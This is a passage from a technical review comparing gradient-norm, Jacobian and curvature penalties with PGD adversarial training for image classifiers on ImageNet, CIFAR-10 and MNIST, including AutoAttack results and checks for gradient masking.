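Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started Swin-B from a public checkpoint already trained to classify clean ImageNet images, which shortened training from 300 epochs to 100, or from about three weeks to one on eight V100 GPUs. Their baseline was PGD-3 adversarial training at 4/255 from a pretrained checkpoint. It used the recipe with the best AutoAttack results on ImageNet at the time, which includes the AdamW optimiser, heavy image augmentation and weight averaging. For the penalty, they kept most of this recipe but halved the learning rate and phased the penalty in over the first five epochs. They used the loss given earlier, with weights of 0.8 on the clean loss and 1.2 on the slope term at ε = 4/255.

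Dividing the whole expression by 0.8 doesn't change where its minimum lies, and leaves L(x) plus 1.5 times the slope term, which is the Taylor estimate of the worst-case loss at 6/255. Training with the penalty therefore corresponds to a budget 1.5 times the test budget, whereas the PGD-3 baseline was trained at the test budget.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 2/255 | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
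|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At 4/255 the penalty reaches 92% of the baseline's robust accuracy, with 0.58 points more clean accuracy and five network passes per batch instead of eight. The paper gives no spread across repeated training runs. Two tables list 51.58% and 51.66% for what appears to be the same penalised network, so the evaluation is fairly stable. The 4.54-point gap at 4/255 is probably real, but the 0.42-point gap at 1/255 could easily be variation between training runs.

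No other group appears to have published a replication or direct critique of this result by October 2026. The closest later work addresses related questions. For example, *DREG* (2026) proposes a penalty on the derivatives of individual layers and uses a squared ℓ2 input-gradient penalty as a baseline. It also describes GeLU as a natural fit for derivative penalties, which agrees with Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, but it doesn't test their comparison with adversarial training.

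### A heavier penalty

The weights 0.8 and 1.2 correspond to λ = 1.2 when the clean loss is weighted by 2 − λ and the penalty by λ. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried other values of λ. To save compute, they fine-tuned the original network for 30 epochs at each value instead of training from scratch. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 52.48% with λ = 1.4, where clean accuracy was 76.28%.

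This raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points, narrowing the gap to adversarial training from 4.54 points to 3.64. But it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points, and the penalised network was now behind adversarial training on both measures. Choosing the best λ by its AutoAttack accuracy also slightly inflates the penalty's result.

By the Taylor estimate, λ = 1.4 corresponds to a budget of about 9.3/255, more than twice the attack's. Heavier penalties didn't help further, though 3.64 points of the gap remained. They should have helped if a steep slope at the clean image were the network's only weakness, so the remaining gap seems to come from something the penalty doesn't measure.

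### Swapping the activation function

To test the effect of the activation function alone, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that takes less time to train than Swin-B. They replaced every ReLU in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GeLU or with SiLU, another smooth function. The swap reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned each network for three epochs, and did the same for the ReLU network. They then trained one copy of each network with PGD-3 and another with the penalty, for 50 epochs. Throughout, they froze the running statistics of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, so that only the activation function differed.

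| Training method | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | GeLU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with SiLU added 23.76 points of robust accuracy with the gradient-norm penalty and 1.80 points with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty had a clean accuracy of only 16.94%, so training itself failed rather than producing an accurate but fragile network. With GeLU, the penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, the same share as on Swin-B.

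The baselines in this table are modest. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured a public adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had 63.99% clean accuracy and 34.96% under AutoAttack, more than any of the six networks above. The SiLU network with the penalty is 4.38 points behind that model and 2.82 points behind its own baseline.

The penalty's strength in this experiment is also unclear. The main text says that the ReLU and GeLU networks used the same weights, and the appendix lists both weights as 0.5 for ResNet-50, which corresponds to a Taylor budget of 4/255. If the appendix is right, the ReLU network failed under a weaker penalty than Swin-B tolerated. The table covers only one strength, so it doesn't show whether a ReLU network could have trained under a lighter penalty and gained some robustness.

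### What ReLU does to the penalty

A ReLU network's gradient is not differentiable everywhere. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that Taylor's theorem therefore may not hold for a penalty on that gradient, and that gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty.

A single unit is enough to show the difficulty with ReLU. Suppose a network computes s = 3 · ReLU(2x + b) at x = 1. When b = −1.9, the unit's input is 0.1, so the unit is on. The slope ds/dx is 3 × 2 = 6, and a squared penalty on it is 36. When b = −2.1, the input is −0.1, so the unit is off and the penalty is 0. Lowering b by 0.2 would therefore remove the penalty, but double backpropagation computes a derivative of zero with respect to b, because the penalty is 36 wherever the unit is on. With SiLU in place of ReLU, the penalty at b = −1.9 is 10.9 and its derivative with respect to b is 19.7, so gradient descent on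 the penalty lowers b and the penalty falls gradually.

Etmann (2019) showed in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* that the weight update for a gradient penalty contains a term with the activation function's second derivative. For ReLU, this term is zero everywhere except at the kink, where the derivative doesn't exist. A penalty on the gradients of the class scores then has no effect on the biases. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for penalties on gradients taken inside a network.

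The loss gradient combines the slopes of the class scores with the errors in the predicted probabilities, and those errors change smoothly with the biases. A penalty on the loss gradient therefore does give the biases a training signal, but only through the network's confidence. Network B in the earlier example lowered its penalty by changing its confidence, without becoming more robust.

Etmann nevertheless expected the problem to be mild in practice. Etmann fitted a ReLU network with hidden layers of eight and five units to a sine curve and varied one weight at a time. For a single data point, the derivative of the penalty jumped. Averaged over a batch of 256 points, the jumps lay close together and the surface looked almost smooth. Etmann thought this explained why such penalties had worked on ReLU networks.

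Averaging the penalty over many inputs doesn't recover the missing derivative. In the one-unit example, the average penalty is 36 times the share of inputs that switch the unit on. That share changes smoothly with b, but double backpropagation still returns a derivative of zero for every input, and therefore for the average. The ResNet-50 experiment used batches of 256 images, and training with ReLU still broke down.

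Smooth activations may also help by limiting how fast the gradient can change between the clean image and the attacked one. *Playing the network backward* (2026) recounts an argument by Dombrowski and colleagues about softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. ReLU's kink leaves the network's second derivatives unbounded. Softplus has a bounded second derivative, so the whole network's second derivatives are bounded too, which limits how much its gradient can change under a perturbation. GeLU and SiLU also have bounded second derivatives, so similar reasoning should apply to them.

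In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with activation functions of adjustable sharpness, using TRADES and two other forms of adversarial training. AutoAttack accuracy was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and lower on either side, so more smoothness did not always help. SiLU (0.5) and GeLU (about 0.8) are well below that range, and ReLU is above it. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once and didn't test gradient penalties. The best sharpness for a penalty could be quite different, because a penalty uses the second derivative in every weight update.

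### The ReLU networks that did train

Earlier CIFAR-10 results weaken the claim that smooth activations are decisive. Finlay and Oberman used standard ReLU networks, and their best network trained with the penalty kept 41.31% accuracy at 8/255 under their four attacks. Their ReLU ResNet-50 also trained normally on ImageNet, although the penalty gave it little robustness at 8/255.

Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference method probably explains much of their success with ReLU networks. The loss difference reflects any unit that switches on or off between the clean image and the point a short step away, and the weight update doesn't need the activation's second derivative. When they computed the penalty exactly, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did, the same ReLU architecture had only 19.63% accuracy at 8/255. Exact penalties on ReLU networks therefore did badly in both studies.

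This doesn't explain the complete breakdown on ResNet-50, because the exact penalty left Finlay and Oberman's network with 87.38% clean accuracy. The two experiments also differ in image size, in the strength and form of the penalty, in the optimiser and in the starting point. The starting point could matter a great deal, because an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has an average gradient norm of 3,013. Multiplying that by ε/σ gives a slope term of about 210 before weighting, far larger than the clean loss of an accurate network.

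Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient norm changes drastically early in training. Even smooth networks collapsed if the warm-up learning rate was too high or the optimiser was not adaptive. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which limits the damage from a sudden jump, so the optimiser may have caused some of the older failures. Neither study tried a finite-difference penalty on a smooth network trained with an adaptive optimiser.

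### Why the gap widens with the budget

The penalised Swin-B is 0.58 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one on clean images, but 0.42 points less accurate at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. Under PGD-100, at budgets up to 32/255, the gap keeps growing past 4/255 but stays below 10 points, and both networks' accuracy eventually falls to zero.

The Taylor expansion predicts a widening gap. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian, the next term of the expansion is

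L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇ₓL(x) + ½ · δᵀHδ

The slope term grows in proportion to the budget and the curvature term with its square, so going from 1/255 to 4/255 multiplies the slope term by 4 and the curvature term by 16. The penalty controls only the slope term at the clean image. PGD-3 training evaluates the loss at the attacked image, so it acts on the sum of all the terms.

The near-tie at small budgets may come partly from the baseline, which makes it weaker evidence for the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 might be larger if they had trained the adversarial network at those budgets instead of at 4/255. Finlay and Oberman's results support this, since at 2/255 their PGD-7 network trained at 2/255 had an error rate about 6 points lower than the one trained at 8/255.

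The measurements in the appendix help distinguish between the two explanations. The table gives averages over ImageNet validation images (3,200 for the first three rows and 10,000 for the last), with standard deviations in brackets. Normalised curvature is the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient, so it measures how quickly the gradient changes relative to its size.

| Quantity | Clean images only | Gradient-norm penalty | PGD-3 adversarial training |
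|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ℓ2 norm | 28.7 | 0.31 (0.67) | 0.31 (0.44) |
| Hessian, largest stretch | about 10⁶ | 0.79 (3.25) | 0.75 (1.71) |
| Normalised curvature | about 10⁴ | 2.15 (1.72) | 2.17 (1.83) |
| Linearity error | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ (1.65 × 10⁻⁴) | 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ (5.08 × 10⁻⁵) |

On clean images, the loss is on average almost equally steep and equally curved in the two robust networks, although only one was trained with an explicit gradient penalty and neither with a curvature penalty. But the gradient and the Hessian vary more from image to image in the penalised network, so it probably has more images where the loss is steep and sharply curved. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this network may have overfitted to clean images, matching the other network there but not in robustness.

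The linearity error is less local. It compares the loss at a point between two random points inside the 4/255 budget with the value on a straight line between their losses, and squares the difference. The penalised network's error is 2.3 times as large, or about 1.5 times before squaring. Random points are also a much weaker test than an attack, which looks for the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

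Even the small Hessian values at the clean image can't guarantee that the loss stays low at the edge of the perturbation budget. Moving all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. If that perturbation lay along the direction of greatest curvature, a Hessian of size 0.79 would add ½ × 0.79 × 6.1², or about 15, to the loss, compared with a loss of 6.9 for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Real attacks gain far less, because the budget limits each pixel value separately and the worst direction is unlikely to fit those limits.

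Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran PGD-5 on 1,000 images and measured the penalised and adversarially trained networks at points along the straight line from each clean image to the attacked one. Very close to the clean image, the adversarially trained network has the higher loss, which fits its slightly lower clean accuracy. Just beyond that, the penalised network's curvature rises sharply. Its gradient norm grows faster than the adversarially trained network's, and its loss ends up higher. The gradient norm increases greatly along the line in both networks, so adversarial training only slows the increase.

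This fits the limited benefit of a heavier penalty. Raising λ flattens the loss at the clean image, where the two networks already match, but how far that flatness extends along the path depends on the network's own smoothness. *DREG* describes one way the flatness could fail to extend. Individual layers can amplify or distort their signals while the gradient of the whole network still looks well behaved. If the distortions cancel at the clean image, a perturbation could stop them from cancelling, although nobody has measured this in the penalised Swin-B.

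### What the robust gradients look like

The penalised network also has small gradients on many clean images that it already misclassifies, where they don't improve robust accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found this by comparing the λ = 1.4 network with the adversarially trained one, whose gradient norms are mostly large on the images it misclassifies. If the two networks' average norms are as close at λ = 1.4 as they are in the table above, the penalised network must have larger gradients than the adversarially trained one on the images it gets right, where an attack can lower accuracy.

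The adversarially trained network also had many more near-zero gradient values in the green channel of the image. Doubling the penalty on that channel didn't reproduce the advantage and reduced AutoAttack accuracy from 51.66% to 51.38%.

Both robust networks have larger gradients where the image has edges. The correlation between log loss-gradient size and log edge strength is about 0.57 for each of them and −0.44 for the ordinary network. To test whether this pattern alone could produce robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B to align the gradient of a class score with the image's edges, without penalising the gradient's size. The network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is 62% of adversarial training's robust accuracy.

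The results depended on exactly how the alignment was defined. The network failed to train when the loss gradient was aligned with the edges. Aligning the absolute value of the class gradient trained well but gave no robustness, because the network met the target with gradients that flipped sign rapidly between neighbouring pixels. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues interpret the successful version as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, since aligning the gradients may also have made them smaller or smoother, and either change could explain the gain.

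### Checks for gradient masking

Small gradients can make an attack fail on images that are not robust. In the study, the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 0.25% accuracy under PGD-10 but 0% under AutoAttack, which broke the few images that had survived PGD-10. The average gradient norm was 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the rest. The network was probably so confident about the surviving images that PGD had almost no gradient to follow.

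Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore tested the penalised Swin-B with several attacks at 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy of the penalised network |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 51.58 |
| PGD-100 | 54 |
| PGD-100 perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network | 63.59 |
| PGD-100 following the raw gradient instead of its sign | 65 |

The direct attack is stronger than the transferred one, as expected when gradients are useful. Accuracy is about 2.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, which is an ordinary difference. By comparison, the public adversarially trained Swin-B loses 3.09 points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack. Doubling the iterations from 100 to 200 for every attack in AutoAttack except Square Attack lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and an extended version with two more attacks lowered it by 0.08. Loss and accuracy also levelled off smoothly as the number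 of PGD steps grew.

These results make serious gradient masking unlikely, and AutoAttack already covers the overconfidence loophole. Nobody has published an attack designed specifically for this network. The curvature measurements suggest that such an attack could start its search some distance from the clean image, where the penalised network's gradient is larger.

### The CIFAR-10 baseline

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, both methods ran for 300 epochs. The penalty had 7.9 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training (77.74% against 69.81%) and 2.45 points less accuracy under AutoAttack (39.60% against 42.05%). Published results for similar networks suggest that this baseline was well below what adversarial training can achieve, so the comparison may make the penalty look better than it is.

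*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared settings for adversarial training at 8/255 on the same dataset. With ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD-10 with five restarts ranged from 46.58% to 53.78% when only the optimiser changed. The baseline of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had 48.85% under PGD-50 with five restarts, a stronger attack, so it would fall in the lower or middle part of that range. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with TRADES at β = 5, had 81.72% clean accuracy and 50.64% under PGD-20. Its clean accuracy was about 12 points higher than the baseline's, with no apparent loss of robustness.

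The penalised network compares less well under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues report 84.88% clean accuracy and 51.69% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with GeLU. This is a demanding benchmark because their three training methods all refine plain PGD training, but the penalised network is 12.1 points behind in robust accuracy and 7.1 points behind in clean accuracy. Finlay and Oberman's gap to PGD-7 training at the same budget was slightly larger, at 12.67 points.

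The penalty might also do better with a better training setup. Even the network trained only on clean images, for 50 epochs, reached 89.38% clean accuracy, compared with 95.64% for Finlay and Oberman's undefended network, so the setup was probably weak overall. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) uses a more typical setup for PreActResNet-18, with a non-adaptive optimiser, random flips and crops, and 110 epochs. But the penalty may not work with that setup, because it collapsed easily on ImageNet without an adaptive optimiser.

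The table also labels the baseline as PGD-3 with ε = 4, although the test budget is 8/255. The label may be left over from the ImageNet table, because training at half the test budget normally gives much higher clean accuracy than 69.81%. The appendix on CIFAR-10 doesn't name the activation function. PreActResNet-18 normally uses ReLU, and if Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues kept it, they successfully trained a ReLU network with an exact gradient penalty, which would conflict with their ResNet-50 experiment.

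## How do Jacobian penalties compare with PGD training?

A gradient-norm penalty flattens the loss, and a network can partly satisfy it by becoming more confident. A Jacobian penalty flattens the logits instead, so extra confidence increases the penalty. In theory this is a better target, but the tests are weak. Of the five main studies, only one used AutoAttack, and only on MNIST.

### What the Jacobian controls

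The chain rule connects the two penalties:

∇ₓL = Σc (p_c − t_c) · ∇ₓz_c

Here p_c is the probability the network gives to class c, and t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and correct, every factor p_c − t_c is close to zero, which creates the confidence loophole. Wu and Li (2024) use this to argue for penalising the logits in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*. A Jacobian penalty has no such factor, so confidence does not weaken it on images the network already classifies correctly.

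Wu and Li also prove that cross-entropy never rises by more than the sum of the absolute changes in the logits. If the logits are linear within the budget, the worst-case loss under an ℓ∞ attack is therefore at most the clean loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. For the earlier example networks at 8/255, this bound is 5.13 for A and 48.2 for B. The true worst-case losses are 3.84 and 38.2, and the Taylor estimates were far below them. A Jacobian penalty thus accounts for curvature in the cross-entropy function but not in the logits.

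It also has a loophole of its own, which is the reverse of the confidence loophole. Dividing all of A's weights by ten cuts its Jacobian penalty from 7.68 to 0.077 without moving the decision boundary. The clean loss works against this, since it rises from 0.313 to 0.644. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, express the balance as a bound. To first order, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that fools the network has length at least

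(gap between the correct logit and the next highest) / (√2 · ‖J(x)‖F)

As in Finlay and Oberman's bound, only the ratio matters.

### Matching the norm to the attack

As with the loss, the ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient limits what an ℓ2 attack can do to it, and the ℓ1 norm limits an ℓ∞ attack. Combining the classes gives the two penalised losses that Wu and Li derive as first-order upper limits on the attacked loss:

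- For ℓ2 attacks: L(x) + ε/2 + ε · ‖J(x)‖²F
- For ℓ∞ attacks: L(x) + ε · Σc Σᵢ |∂z_c/∂xᵢ|

The difference between the norms can be large. Suppose one logit depends on a single pixel value with slope 1, and another depends equally on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image with slope 1/55.4 each. Both add the same amount to a Frobenius penalty, but an ℓ∞ attacker can move the second logit 55 times as far.

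In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) note that shrinking the Frobenius norm also limits the ℓ1 norm, but only to within a factor of √(inputs × classes), about 175 on CIFAR-10. They kept the Frobenius norm because random projections can estimate it with little compute, while calculating it exactly takes one backward pass per class. Most later work also used the Frobenius norm, even when testing against ℓ∞ attacks.

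### Early tests with weak baselines

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained small convolutional networks normally, then continued training with the Jacobian penalty added. Their main attack was DeepFool, which treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps towards the nearest one and repeats until the label changes. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation DeepFool needed on CIFAR-10, as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm.

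| Training method | Clean accuracy | Average perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.79 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial training | 88.88 | 1.23 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 88.56 | 1.43 |
| Penalty on differences between logit gradients | 88.91 | 2.08 |
| Jacobian penalty | 89.16 | 3.42 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 88.49 | 6.03 |

The Jacobian penalty did much better than the gradient-norm penalty on the same network, which supports the argument for penalising logits. The comparison with adversarial training is much less useful because the baseline was the older method of adding perturbed images to the training data, without PGD, and it had almost no effect. DeepFool also calculates its steps with the first-order distance formula that leads to the bound above, so an attack that didn't rely on that formula would have been a better test.

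The other two attacks were FGSM and JSMA. Under FGSM, the Jacobian penalty had the highest accuracy of the methods used alone on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under JSMA, its accuracy was again the highest on CIFAR-10 but was below the gradient-norm penalty's on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the MNIST result to a mismatch of norms, since JSMA limits the number of changed pixels and the penalty targets ℓ2 perturbations. But the penalty also did well against FGSM, an ℓ∞ attack, so a mismatch doesn't always make it ineffective.

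Hoffman and colleagues tested networks against stronger attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their baseline was FGSM training with a budget drawn at random between 0 and 0.01 (about 2.6/255). On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty alone beat this baseline under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, the penalty also helped against Carlini–Wagner, but the PGD results were mixed at larger budgets when they combined the penalty with adversarial training. They suspect that PGD is too simple a search to find the closest adversarial images. The difference in norms could also explain the mixed results, because their PGD attack used an ℓ∞ budget while Carlini–Wagner is an ℓ2 attack. The ImageNet results are preliminary, with one run per setting and no adversarially trained network.

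Their measurements suggest that some of the penalty's effect comes from the small-logit loophole. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm of one network from 115.1 to 4.0. If the gap between the logits had stayed the same, the bound above would be 29 times larger. But Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty can typically double the distance needed to fool a network before clean accuracy suffers much. The gap must therefore have shrunk a great deal too, although the bound is loose and the two figures don't come from one matched experiment.

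### A claim to beat PGD training

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, report the largest advantage for a Jacobian penalty. On CIFAR-10, their network had 57.6% robust accuracy under PGD-7 at 8/255 and 90.1% clean accuracy. They list 46.1% and 87.0% for PGD adversarial training.

J-SIGR adds two penalties to the clean loss: the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, and a gradient-norm penalty that skips the pixels that matter most to the prediction. To find those pixels, it computes the gradient at a noisy copy of the image and passes that gradient through a small layer trained to make its output look like the image, an idea from Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks.

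There are several reasons to doubt the 11.5-point lead:

- Seven PGD steps are a weak test of a network trained to have small gradients, and Liu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.
- The baseline looks low. Mądry and colleagues' network had 50.0% accuracy under PGD-7, though it may have been larger.
- TRADES reached 56.61% under PGD-20 with 84.92% clean accuracy on a large network. Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on ResNet-20 with at most 36 channels, and it would be surprising if so small a network beat TRADES on both measures.
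- Their measurements of the Jacobian norm go the wrong way. In a variant that penalises the norm at each layer, it is at least 12 times larger at every layer than in an undefended network.
- ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, fooled 49% of 200 images on a ResNet-18 trained with J-SIGR. PGD-7 produced only 42.4% error in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues give no budget for ZOO, so this doesn't prove gradient masking, but a gradient-free attack that appears to beat PGD calls for a check.

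However, perturbations transferred from a PGD-trained network left J-SIGR with 78.14% accuracy, so the transferred attack was weaker than the direct one, as it should be. Without a stronger attack, the 57.6% is best read as an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy.

### Robust loss and the generalisation gap

Despite its title, the paper by Wu and Li contains no experiment with adversarial training. Its "Jacobian regularized loss" and "adversarially robust loss" both belong to the same network, trained with the penalty, and the second is that network's loss under PGD attack. During training, the PGD loss stayed below the penalised loss and fell along with it, on both training and test images. Minimising the penalised loss therefore reduced the PGD loss in this experiment, but the result can't show whether PGD training would have reduced it more.

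The experiment used a five-layer fully connected network, trained on 1,000 MNIST images and attacked with PGD-20. The table gives the ℓ∞ results at a budget of 0.03, about 7.7/255. The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus that on the test images.

| Penalty weight | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5 | 70.3 | 14.4 |
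| 0.001 | 92.7 | 87.2 | 12.8 |
| 0.005 | 92.8 | 88.7 | 11.0 |

The penalty improved all three measures. Clean accuracy probably rose because the network can overfit 1,000 training images, and the penalty limits that. Under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 69.2% to 87.6%, but the gap between training and test robust accuracy widened from 12.6 to 13.3 points and then narrowed to 11.3. The gap alone is a poor measure of robustness because it can also be small when the network is not robust on its training images.

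The weights in the table are also much smaller than the theory requires. At a budget of 0.03, the weight in the ℓ∞ limit should be 0.03, six times the largest in the table. Wu and Li expected the full weight to over-regularise the network, so they scale it down. With the smaller weight, the regularised loss is no longer guaranteed to exceed the loss under attack, even to first order.

Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the generalisation gap that grows with the Jacobian norm and with √(parameters / training images). For this network, with a measured norm of 76.7 and roughly 100,000 weights, one term of the bound is above 10,000. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so the bound is too loose to predict the size of the gap. The theorem is still a reason to expect a smaller Jacobian norm to help.

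### A penalty without input derivatives

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) is the only one of these comparisons that uses AutoAttack. Its penalty estimates the network's sensitivity from how the ReLU units change the signal during an ordinary forward pass. It isn't strictly a Jacobian penalty, because it never differentiates with respect to the input.

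Suppose a layer produces the signal z. ReLU replaces the negative entries with zeros, which changes z by ReLU(z) − z. Let v be this difference scaled to length 1. For that particular z, ReLU has the same effect as multiplying by the matrix I − vvᵀ. Substituting such a matrix for every ReLU splits the network into a linear part that is the same for all images and a correction that depends on the image. The correction's rank is at most the number of ReLU layers, so it can respond to only a few input directions.

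The training method works as follows:

1. Run the network forward and record ReLU(z) − z at each ReLU layer.
2. Pass each difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. This gives one vector φ of logit changes per ReLU layer.
3. Add γφ to the network's logits, where γ is a random number between −1 and 1, and compute the cross-entropy against the class that the network currently predicts.
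4. Sum these losses over the layers and add the sum to the clean loss, with a weight that keeps it at 1% of the clean loss.

The penalty is large when one of the vectors φ is big enough to change the prediction. After training, these vectors were about 100 times smaller than in an ordinary network. But the penalty doesn't measure how far an input has to move to change the prediction, and it doesn't use the correct label. It therefore targets sensitivity in general rather than the direction of the nearest mistake.

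Johnson and Rim tested whether attacks depend on the few input directions in the expansion. Their MNIST network has seven ReLU layers once they rewrite its max-pooling layers as ReLUs, so the expansion has seven directions in a 784-dimensional input space. They took the perturbations that AutoAttack found against an undefended network and removed the components along those seven directions. The attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

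They then compared the penalty with PGD-3 and PGD-40 training. Perturbation size is the perturbation's ℓ2 norm divided by the image's, so 0.150 corresponds to an absolute norm of about 1.4. They trained both PGD networks at a perturbation size of 0.075. The figures are accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Relative ℓ2 size | No defence | Householder penalty | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.48 | 99.53 | 99.43 | 99.46 |
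| 0.012 | 99.10 | 99.20 | 99.17 | 99.16 |
| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.075 | 88.40 | 94.94 | 96.15 | 96.64 |
| 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

Johnson and Rim conclude that the penalty matches PGD-40 training up to 0.012 and PGD-3 training up to 0.020. The first match means little, because at 0.012 PGD-40 training is only 0.06 points better than no defence, or six test images out of 10,000.

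At budgets from 0.050 to 0.150, the penalty provides between 73% and 79% of the improvement that PGD-40 training provides over no defence. PGD-40 is ahead by 1.70 points at the training budget of 0.075 and by 15.70 points at 0.150. PGD-3 training is a fairer comparison on compute, since it takes about 13.4 seconds per epoch, against 12.7 for the penalty and 110.5 for PGD-40. At 0.150, PGD-3 is 12.20 points ahead of the penalty.

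Under ℓ∞ attacks, PGD-40 training gives higher accuracy than the Jacobian penalty at every budget tested, with 47.76% against 12.57% at a budget of 0.150. The PGD networks were trained on ℓ2 perturbations, so neither method was designed for ℓ∞ attacks. Johnson and Rim point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.150 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 4.2 on MNIST, three times the largest ℓ2 budget in the table.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the penalty's results. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, and perturbations of size 0.075 transferred from a second network trained with the penalty left accuracy at 97.28%, compared with 94.94% under the direct attack. Network selection may have slightly favoured the penalty, because Johnson and Rim chose its network from 25 random initialisations by validation accuracy and don't describe doing the same for the PGD baselines.

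Their work also shows that PGD alone can overstate robustness. On the undefended network at a relative size of 0.100, 20 runs of PGD with 1,000 steps each succeeded on 9.79% of images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01%. The earlier Jacobian studies used far fewer PGD steps.

### How far MNIST results carry

MNIST is an easy dataset on which ordinary networks already resist small perturbations. In the DeepFool tests by Jakubovitz and Giryes, fooling an undefended network took an average perturbation of 20.67% of the image's norm on MNIST and 1.21% on CIFAR-10. The Householder penalty matches PGD-40 training at a relative budget of 0.012, which is about enough to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but lowers an undefended network's accuracy on MNIST by only 0.38 points. The two studies used different networks and attacks, but the 17-fold difference between the datasets is too large for that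 to matter much.

Clean accuracy is also near its ceiling on MNIST, so we can't tell from MNIST results whether a method sacrifices clean accuracy for robustness. The Householder penalty needs an extra partial forward pass for every ReLU layer, and a deep network has many more than seven such layers. Johnson and Rim don't claim that its accuracy or useful range of budgets would carry over to larger images. The pattern across budgets is the part of their result most likely to carry over, since the penalised Swin-B on ImageNet also fell further behind adversarial training as the budget grew.

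## How do curvature and local-linearity penalties compare with PGD training?

Gradient-norm and Jacobian penalties do worse relative to adversarial training as the perturbation budget grows, probably because they don't control curvature. Several groups have therefore penalised curvature or the error of a linear approximation to the loss. CURE, a curvature penalty, came within 4 to 8 points of PGD training on CIFAR-10. SOAR, which penalises both slope and curvature, beat PGD training under PGD attacks, but its accuracy dropped sharply under parts of AutoAttack. The local-linearity penalty beat its PGD-trained baselines under a strong attack, though it also runs an attack during training.

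### Why curvature matters

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first measured how adversarial training changes the loss surface. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, for 20 epochs on images attacked with DeepFool. Before and after fine-tuning, they computed the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian at 100 test images. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature along one direction in the 3,072-dimensional input space. The original network had a few very large eigenvalues, and fine-tuning shrank them sharply.

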